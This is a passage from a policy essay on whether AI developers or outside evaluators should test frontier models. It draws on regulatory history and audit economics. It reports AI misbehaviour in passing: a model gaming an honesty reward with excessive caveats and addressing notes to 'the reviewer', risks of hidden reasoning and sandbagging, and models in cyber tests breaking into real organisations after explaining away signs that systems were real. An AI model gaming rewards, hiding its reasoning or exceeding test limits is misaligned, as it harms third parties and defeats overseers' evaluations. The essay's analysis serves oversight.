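Outsiders can overlook risks too, and a developer that controls access can stop them from testing some of the risks they choose. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the more basic objection that evaluation organisations let developers continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that it is safe. If this is right, choosing better tests is not enough, because a model can still be released with risks that nobody tested. This is a good reason not to treat a clean result as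 permission to release a model, but it gives no reason to prefer the developer's own choice of risks. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the risks it did not test.

### Which tests gain most from outsiders

In his notes, Buck distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR and UK AISI generate facts when they run a dangerous-capability evaluation and record what the model does. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions. Buck finds it strange that proposals for AI auditing so often combine the two, since they may require very different skills. He suspects that when AI is most dangerous, outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts and developers should report the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry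 body, makes a similar distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence.

Outsiders add most by running tests themselves when a clean result depends on the tester's effort. Attacks on safeguards, security and monitoring are therefore strong candidates for outside testing, as is the search for hidden capabilities. Outsiders add less by repeating a fixed set of questions marked by a computer, because a reviewer could catch most errors at lower cost by inspecting the logs and rerunning a sample. A reviewer can also use records to check how much computing power was used to train a model.

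OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are harder to classify because outsiders reviewed them but did not run them. In an adversarial test, such as retraining a model to find its worst possible behaviour, a weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is. The reviewers could judge whether OpenAI's attempt was serious, but they could not rule out a better attack that neither they nor OpenAI had thought of.

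Outsiders can improve the analysis of evidence because it depends so much on judgement. People can often disagree about whether a set of scores shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and an employee who wants the launch to go ahead may lean towards concluding that it has not. An outsider can form a separate opinion without much computing power. That opinion still relies on the developer's facts, so the outsider could check a few of them at random. The developer would then have reason to get all of them right, because it would not know which ones the outsider would choose.

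### The Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear regulators had a conflict of interest and relied heavily on information from the companies they regulated. In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. Two years later, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside experts wrote that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public.

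While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners then voted three to one to permit construction, provided the company settled the safety questions before operating the reactor. They refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report and offered it to their congressional oversight committee only if it kept the contents confidential. In the regulator's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000) blames the priority the AEC gave to promoting nuclear power. Its officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

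The advisers had been honest about their doubts but had no power over the decision. Congress first responded with a 1957 law that made the committee's reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. Congressional staff had also considered separating regulation from promotion but advised against it, mainly because they thought a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress finally split the AEC in 1974. By then, critics were comparing the agency, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to a fox guarding a henhouse, though President Nixon had asked for a new agency that would focus on licensing plants, presumably to speed up licensing.

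The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the final say on safety, and Walker judges that promotional aims were less likely to override its decisions. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, found that separating regulation from promotion had changed less than Congress intended. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The overview section *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* said that some of the "old promotional philosophy" had survived.

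The NRC also depended on the utilities for many of its facts. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's main inspector completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. After operators at a different plant shut off the emergency cooling water during an incident, another inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to consider a related danger. He reached two of the commissioners a week before the accident.

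We can't tell from one accident whether the NRC kept reactors safer than an undivided AEC would have. The split removed a formal conflict of interest, and Walker's account suggests this gave safety officials more authority. But the staff could keep their old attitudes and continue to rely on the companies, and the Kemeny Commission called for changes "above all" in the NRC's attitudes.

### The Minerals Management Service

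The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, both collected revenue from offshore oil and gas and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. A national commission concluded that the immediate causes were mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's summary of its findings.

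The commission also blamed the regulator. It wrote that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, said that because of this conflict of interest, revenue had consistently come before safety. The investigators saw other problems too. MMS lacked technical expertise, and its funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, a consortium for Arctic research. A completely independent regulator with the same staff might also have missed the danger. The commission wanted the safety office to be more independent and to pay enough to attract leading technical people, KUNC (2011) reported.

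The Interior Department began to divide MMS within weeks of the explosion. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, the commission's chairmen thought this first attempt too weak because the new divisions still reported to the same senior official. In 2011, the department put leasing and safety enforcement in separate bureaus.

No American offshore spill since then has been as large, but this is weak evidence that separation helped, because MMS also went 28 years without a comparable spill before Deepwater Horizon. Inspections, penalties and near-misses would be better evidence, though even an improvement in those could have come from better staffing.

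In July 2026, the Interior Secretary signed an order recombining the two bureaus, as Stevenson reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). The department promised better coordination and greater efficiency with no loss of safety protections, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to Rep. Huffman's office, in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. The cuts would make the merger a less useful test of whether separation mattered, because if enforcement weakened, it would be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

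### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Of these precedents, the closest to a developer testing its own model comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed selected Boeing employees to certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries. According to Brundage and colleagues, this delegation grew until Boeing was certifying 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

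Investigators put much of the blame on commercial pressure. Managers who wanted to keep to Boeing's schedule often overruled technical experts who raised concerns. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety problem. As at the AEC in 1956, the people who wanted the project to go ahead had authority over the experts who voiced doubts.

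Boeing's arrangement resembled the internal protections that an AI developer might offer instead of outside testing. Some employees had a formal duty to someone other than their managers, but the surveys suggest that for many of them this was not enough. The case does not prove that every such arrangement will fail. Commercial aviation in developed countries has an exceptional safety record, and the FAA had relied on some delegation before it expanded the practice so far. The amount of work the FAA delegated, and its ability to check that work, may have mattered as much as who employed the certifiers.

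Congress responded in 2020 by limiting self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthening protection for whistleblowers. Airliner crashes are too rare to show within a few years whether this has helped. Repeating the surveys would give an earlier indication. If about as many employees still reported undue pressure, the reform would not have fixed the main problem.

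## What separation costs inside the company: knowledge, speed and responsibility

Boeing's certifiers were under pressure from their managers, but they also knew the aircraft. An outsider who takes over such a job is more independent but knows less about the product. For an AI developer, separation can also mean that testing comes too late, the company loses the skill to fix problems found in testing, and its staff come to think of safety as someone else's job. Developers can reduce each of these drawbacks, though some remedies are expensive.

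### What the training staff know

The people who train a model know which tasks they trained it on, which rewards it learned to get by cheating, and which odd behaviours it developed. A test report describes how the finished model performed and includes little of this history.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They traced this to training tasks that did mention one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the tasks. An outsider with access only to the finished model might have noticed the notes but would have struggled to work out where they came from.

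Some of this knowledge changes what a test result means. Anthropic also found that in a fraction of its training runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An evaluator who reads the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging should trust it less after such training, but usually only the developer can say whether that training happened.

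A developer can share much of this by opening its records and letting its staff talk. When Anthropic hired METR to investigate security incidents in 2026, it let employees give METR confidential information. In October it also gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Outsiders with such access still have to know what to ask, and engineers have some hunches that nobody has written down.

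Familiarity can also mislead. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. People who know a system well tend to test for the problems they already expect. It therefore makes sense for the training staff to brief the outsiders fully and then let them choose what to test.

### Testing while the model changes

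A model can cause harm before release. Someone may steal its weights during training, or the developer's staff may give it access to the company's own code and computers. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for twelve weeks and outsiders test it during the last two. Even a perfect outside test would not protect the company or the public during the first ten.

Problems found late are also harder to fix. Anthropic lost only three days of training because its staff caught the reviewer habit early. If an outsider had found it just before release, the company might have had to repeat far more of the training or release the model with the habit. Outside testers who visit only occasionally also could not have done the work Anthropic did in April, when it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, including ways for the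 model to cheat.

Even when outside testers are brought in, they may have very little time. Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability, typically delivers results in 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In that time it runs thousands of simulations, usually on more than one model.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warned in its August 2025 report *Third-Party Assessments* that an outside review of a developer's safety reasoning covers one moment and may miss later changes. But the Forum also expects developers to bring in outsiders at the times "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing to the developer.

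Contracts or laws could require earlier access. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover a company's released products, its internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions. A developer could run cheap automated tests throughout training and agree to call in outsiders whenever the scores rise by a set amount, or before its own staff start using the model. Each extra visit takes staff time and exposes valuable secrets to more people, so most continuous testing will probably stay in-house.

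Outsiders could find out whether earlier access is worthwhile by testing saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. If most dangerous abilities appeared only in the final version, early visits would add little. If the abilities had been present for months, there would be a strong case for paying for those visits.

### The skill to repair what a test finds

Engineers who attack a safeguard learn how it fails, which helps them repair it. A developer that disbands its testing team may still receive excellent outside reports but have nobody who can judge whether they are right or what to change. Cohen and Levinthal described a similar problem in industrial research in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), where they argued that a company's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows, so doing its own research also helps it learn from other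 people's.

If a developer's engineers lost skill, mitigation would become more expensive and the developer would have less incentive to do it. In the earlier illustration, a good outside test raised the developer's value from a mitigation to 3.36, above its cost of 3. If the engineers were out of practice and the same work cost 3.5, the cost would exceed the value.

The Forum points out that outside specialists spare developers from keeping large standing teams for every possible risk. A developer that needs a virologist for a few weeks a year can reasonably hire one for that time. It has more reason to keep its own staff where testing and fixing problems require the same day-to-day knowledge, as they do for a model's behaviour and its safeguards.

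The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. The Forum is funded by industry, and its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The conclusion suits them because it leaves their own teams in charge and treats outside testing as something to add "where appropriate". The argument about skill is still a sound reason to keep internal testers, but it doesn't justify letting developers decide alone when outside testing is appropriate.

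The leading developers still test their own models, so the loss of skill is a prediction. It is most likely to come true at a smaller company that never builds a testing team because it can buy the results.

### When safety becomes someone else's job

People often feel less bound to act when someone else could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Each student heard what sounded like another having a seizure, but the other voices were recordings. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought they alone could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

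A real victim would have been safer than the 31% figure suggests. If five bystanders each had that chance of helping and decided independently, the chance that at least one would help would be 84%, almost the same as with a single bystander, because the larger number of people makes up for each one being less likely to help.

The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous-capability evaluation, because one alarm may be enough. Suppose the developer's staff catch 50% of dangers and an outside evaluator, working independently, catches 80%. Together they catch 90%. If the staff relax and catch only 20%, the total is still 84%. But if the evaluator catches only 30%, the total falls from 65% to 44% when the staff relax, which is below the 50% they first caught alone.

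An outside evaluator can raise the alarm when the company's staff do not, but it cannot carry out mitigations for them, such as retraining the model or securing the weights. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore more dangerous if it spreads from testing to the rest of the company's safety work.

Giving a particular person the job can counteract the effect. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Moriarty had a researcher on a beach ask some sunbathers to watch his things while he was away. When someone posing as a thief took his radio, 95% of those he had asked tried to stop the theft, compared with 20% of the others. A developer can do the same by making a named executive responsible for each danger, whoever runs the test.

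An outside check might also weaken staff's existing motives, an effect economists call crowding-out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late to collect their children. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, while the other four saw no such rise. Lateness stayed high after the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

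Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the centre would respond, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Either could happen at an AI developer. Engineers who used to worry about a model might decide that a pass from the evaluator means they no longer need to. Managers who had feared the consequences of a dangerous model might learn that a bad result leads only to a short delay.

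The size of the penalty matters, however. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports another experiment, in which students answered fewer test questions correctly for a tiny payment than for none, but more for a larger payment. A developer that stands to lose a lot from a bad result may therefore work harder even if its staff feel less obliged to.

Companies also differ from groups of strangers or parents because they can assign tasks, reward people for raising concerns and dismiss those who neglect their duties. Hiring an evaluator might even persuade staff that the company takes a danger seriously. None of these experiments involved a company with an outside evaluator, so they show that the effect is plausible but give little evidence of its size. A developer could look for the effect by counting the safety concerns its staff raise before and after it hires an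 evaluator. A lasting fall would support the worry, unless the models had also become safer.

### The cyber tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models from four developers broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability in environments that Irregular had supplied. The environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic and OpenAI thought they were closed off and the models had been told the same in their instructions. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards so that the testers could measure their full ability.

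Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

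Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also been involved in an incident. Meta confirmed its own case in early August, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026), and Google confirmed its own in September, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

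The fault was hard to spot because it rarely had any effect. Anthropic's three incidents involved only six runs, and the company had generally reviewed a sample of its test records. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a batch that their earlier search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

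The companies assigned responsibility differently. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular but said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI attributed its case to a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment and promised to review how it agrees on the scope, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

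Irregular also said that all the disclosures concerned one underlying issue, which began in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record noted that Irregular did not give a total number of incidents.

Commentators mostly blamed the way the companies had run the tests. Thallam (2026) argued in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. The publication Effort held Anthropic and Irregular jointly responsible for Anthropic's incidents, according to AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches*. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and at least 80 other incidents, alleging that the company had failed to safeguard and oversee its testing (Grande,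 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the test environment was only part of the cause, because its models had also tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly put the task ahead of possible harm. In a simulated version of one kind of test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Only the developer can retrain a model to correct this behavior, although a more careful contractor could have kept the connection closed.

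A check by either company could have revealed the open connection, so each may have left the job to the other. But neither has said that it did, and haste alone could explain the failure. The clearest sign of neglect is in Anthropic's account of its own security work. From April, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it later admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

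Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed its internal tests after a brief pause and had restarted the external ones by 31 August. It asked outside partners to confirm before each test that the environment was isolated, to tell the model which systems were off limits, and to monitor the test as it ran. During the halt, outsiders could not test the hacking ability of Anthropic's unreleased models. The halt was a sensible response to a real danger, but it meant that a failure in one contractor's tests interrupted other contractors' work.

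Separate testers can still detect incidents quickly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during a cyber test, and models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test's limits. The institute's security monitoring detected this three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for months. The institute was as separate from the developers as Irregular was, but it was monitoring its own test.

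### An independent authority inside the organisation

A company can also give some of its own employees the independence of an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that sufficiently independent internal assessors could carry out open-ended tests. A unit of such assessors would know the model and be present throughout its training, and the company would keep the unit's skills. The unit would need its own budget and the authority to refuse requests from the people building the product.

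The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an arrangement of this kind to NASA in 2003. That February, the space shuttle Columbia had broken up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements, and the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money.

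The Board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would alone be able to grant exceptions to them. The authority would also analyse hazards, decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

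NASA had received similar advice after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but the Board found 17 years later that it still lacked the authority and independent funding to do the job.

This time NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to take charge of the requirements for particular systems. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced this arrangement with one that works largely through the directors of its field centres. The directors are outside the management of individual programmes, but they have an interest in their centres' success. NASA still has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health.

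The new arrangement faced a test in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam on another part of its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. Neither appealed, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

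The shuttle's 22 flights after the loss of Columbia, all without a fatal accident, are weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three. Any improvement could also have come from changes to the fuel tank and new inspections in orbit. The dispute over Discovery shows more clearly what the authority achieved. Two senior officials could oppose a launch without answering to the managers in charge of its schedule, but the head of the agency could still overrule them.

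An AI developer that set up a similar unit would have to decide who could overrule it. If the chief executive could overrule it, the unit would be an adviser with a secure budget. If only the board could, the unit would have something closer to a veto, though the directors would still have a financial interest in the release. The disagreement at NASA was public, so Griffin had to defend his decision openly, whereas a private company could overrule its safety unit without anyone outside finding out.

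## Why dedicated evaluators can be cheaper and better, and where that advantage ends

If every developer set up an independent unit like NASA's, each would have to build its own tests, and the companies would pay several times for much the same work. A dedicated evaluator can build a test once and use it on many developers' models. It can then charge developers less or spend the savings on a better test. The savings depend on which costs developers can share and which recur with every model.

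### Costs an evaluator can pay once

Test tasks are the most obvious shared cost. METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the part on capabilities used four of METR's own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. The progress report does not give the cost of these tasks, but METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. Narrower tests can cost much less. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, lists grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for work on testing whether models manipulate people.

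Many tasks also need a human baseline, a record of how long skilled people take to do them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. At an assumed $1,000 per attempt, the whole set would cost about $460,000. An evaluator can then compare every later model with these baselines without paying for new ones.

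The software for running tests is reusable too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a shared program that runs evaluations on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time needed from weeks to hours. Its 21,730 runs tested nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. METR has released its own platform, Hawk, for others to use, and at least one government unit does. In 2024 a group of philanthropic funders committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND, partly to develop tools that every frontier developer could use. RAND (2024) expected sharing these tools to make it much easier for new evaluators to enter the field.

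Weapons expertise and secure facilities are harder to price. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks require classified information. Some company employees can get security clearances, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult for private companies, and impossible with the most sensitive material. Governments already have cleared weapons experts and secure facilities, so testing one more model adds relatively little cost. Many biological tests, such as measuring how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, need no clearance.

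Even an evaluator that handles no state secrets has to protect the secrets of several companies. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. A shared evaluator can spread the cost of good security over many clients, but it also keeps those clients' secrets in one place, where thieves could look for all of them.

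### The average cost per model

Let F be the cost of building the tests, n the number of models tested with them, and v the cost of testing each model. Then:

average cost per model = F/n + v

Suppose there are five developers with four models each, F is $10 million and v is $0.5 million. The table compares three arrangements. In the last one, two evaluators each build a suite and test all 20 models.

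| Arrangement | Building tests | Running them | Total | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer builds its own suite | $50m | $10m | $60m | $3m |
| One evaluator tests every model | $10m | $10m | $20m | $1m |
| Two evaluators test every model | $20m | $20m | $40m | $2m |

These figures are assumptions, but they are close to the sums evaluators handle. An F of $10 million is twice what METR sought for one line of work for a year. The computing cost in v can be tiny. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees to the model's provider. Most of v is people's time. For example, Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to send a team of six to OpenAI for four months, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two person-years of work, or $0.5 million at an assumed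 $250,000 per person-year.

The savings could also pay for a better test. With the $60 million that the five developers would spend separately, a shared evaluator could run all 20 tests and still have $50 million to spend on the suite. It could hire more virologists, write harder tasks and try more ways of eliciting the models' abilities. Nobody has shown how much the extra money would improve accuracy, and the gain from each additional million probably shrinks.

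An evaluator that tests many models can also learn things that a team with one model might miss. Kapoor and Stroebl found that raising agents' reasoning effort made them less accurate in most runs, so a tester who assumed that the highest setting always brings out a model's full ability could get a false negative. Their benchmarks covered ordinary work such as coding and customer service, but dangerous-capability evaluations use the same kinds of agent. In a report to its donors, METR makes a stronger claim for its four-company report, saying that broad analysis and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier work. The effect of breadth is hard to separate from that of access.

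Companies that sell testing also argue that sharing it saves money and time. When Scale AI announced a partnership with the US government's institute in early 2025, it said a developer could test a model once and share the results with a network of institutes around the world. Governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which Scale AI called costly and time-consuming. Scale AI stood to gain if governments agreed, but one shared test does cost less than many separate ones, as long as it covers what every government needs to know.

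### How size can protect honesty

A large evaluator may also be harder to corrupt. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, explained why this could be true of accounting firms. Once an auditor has learned a client's business, it can audit that client more cheaply than a newcomer could. Keeping the client is therefore profitable, which tempts the auditor to overlook problems. But if it is caught, it may also lose the profit from its other clients, so an auditor with many clients risks more by protecting any one of them.

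Suppose an evaluator has c clients, each worth R in future profit. If it reports a danger, the client leaves and the evaluator loses R. If it conceals the danger, it keeps the client unless someone exposes the concealment, which happens with probability p. Exposure would lose it all c clients, so concealment costs pcR on average. Honesty therefore costs no more than concealment when c is at least 1/p.

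If p is 0.2, the evaluator needs five clients, which is about how many leading developers there are. Five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety in September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. On these figures, a private evaluator would have to work for practically the whole industry before its reputation was worth more to it than any single client.

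The result depends on the assumption that all clients are equal. If they are unequal, honesty about a developer pays only if that developer's share of the evaluator's profit is at most p. A developer that supplied 40% of the profit could count on lenient treatment unless p was at least 0.4. The same threshold applies if the clients are equal but an honest report also scares away a second client.

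The chance of exposure, p, may also be well below 0.2. A bank whose auditor conceals faulty accounts may soon run out of money, but if an evaluator conceals a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, nobody may find out unless someone uses the model that way or an employee speaks up. With a p of 0.05, the evaluator would need 20 clients. A regulator could raise p by occasionally sending the evaluator a disguised model with a planted dangerous capability and checking whether the evaluator reports it. If p rose to 0.5, two clients would be enough. But someone would have to create the dangerous models and keep them secure, and an evaluator familiar with the industry might recognise them as decoys.

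The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows another weakness. Enron, the energy company whose accounts Andersen approved, paid it $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm that depended so little on one client should have been strict. Andersen approved misleading accounts anyway, and its clients left when the scandal broke. One plausible explanation is that the partners who handled Enron had much more at stake in that client than the firm did. An AI evaluator with many clients could have the same problem if a few of its staff spent a year inside one developer and hoped to stay there. To reduce that risk, it might rotate them or have colleagues who don't work with that developer approve the findings.

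Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, extended the argument from firm size to market structure. He studied certifiers who could accept a bribe to approve a bad product. A certifier refuses only if its future business is worth more than the bribe, so it must charge enough to make that business valuable. The price needed to keep it honest can exceed what an ordinary monopolist would charge. But a certifier with more customers can earn the same future profit at a lower price. Strausz concluded that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could.

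METR accepts no payment from AI companies, so it has no fees to lose, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free use of released ones, and a developer could withdraw either. The arithmetic still applies if METR values its access to each developer about equally. Evaluators that charge may worry that publishing an unfavourable report will lose them clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expressed this worry to CNBC (2026) from an auditor's point of view: "Is my business going to dry up?"

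### What reduces the saving

An outside evaluator has to learn each developer's systems before it can test there. When Anthropic brought in six METR researchers, it gave them company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If set-up cost the evaluator $3 million at each of the five developers in the example, the shared arrangement would cost $35 million instead of $20 million. It would stop saving money once set-up reached $8 million per developer. Set-up also makes an evaluator expensive to replace, which is the source of the profit in DeAngelo's argument.

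Some elicitation work has to be redone for every model. Thurnherr and colleagues note that manual methods can require repeated adjustment to a particular model, so an evaluator cannot prepare them fully in advance. Suppose this raises v from $0.5 million to $2.5 million for everyone. Five separate suites then cost $100 million and a shared one costs $60 million. Sharing still saves $40 million, but that is two-fifths of the cost of separate suites, down from two-thirds. The share saved will probably keep falling as evaluators move from single models to groups of cooperating agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each such step introduces more sources of variation in the results, and an evaluator needs more runs to average them out.

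Tests also become outdated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR couldn't set a firm upper limit because the suite had too few tasks that were beyond the model's ability.

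Sharing saves more when tests have to be replaced more often. If every suite in the example has to be built twice, the five separate suites cost $110 million and the shared one $30 million, so the saving doubles to $80 million. Sharing loses its advantage only if a shared suite wears out faster than a private one, and in the example it would have to wear out five times as fast.

Leaks could cause this. An evaluator usually sends its questions to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer may be able to keep a copy and then train its next model to fail or refuse those tasks. If one of the five developers passed the questions on, or they appeared on the public internet, every developer's results would become suspect. Google has tried out a system that hides the questions from it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google's researchers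 wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and thought the system would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Such protection could let a shared suite last about as long as a private one.

### When everyone has the same blind spot

A mistake in a shared test affects every developer that relies on it. The open internet connection in Irregular's cyber tests affected models from four developers. Mistakes in method can spread further. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart of task lengths has become a leading indicator of AI progress even though its tasks are unrealistic and its estimates of how long humans take come from a very small and biased sample. METR has been open about the unrealistic tasks but, Witkin thinks, less open about the sample. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace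 human workers or threaten humanity. That is too strong if the purpose is to compare models on the same software tasks. But forecasters, journalists and developers all use the chart, so a bias in it would mislead them in the same direction.

Whether a shared blind spot is worse than several separate ones depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose all five developers have a model with the same dangerous ability, and any test has an 80% chance of catching it. If they share one test, there is a 20% chance that it misses the ability in all five models. With five independent tests, the chance that all five models are missed is 0.03%, but the chance that at least one is missed is 67%.

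The shared test is safer if each developer acts only on its own result and one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but if any alarm makes all five developers re-examine their models, independent tests are much safer. The case for independent tests therefore depends heavily on developers and evaluators sharing their findings. Commercial rivals may be reluctant to do this, and so may evaluators who sell their methods.

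### One evaluator or several

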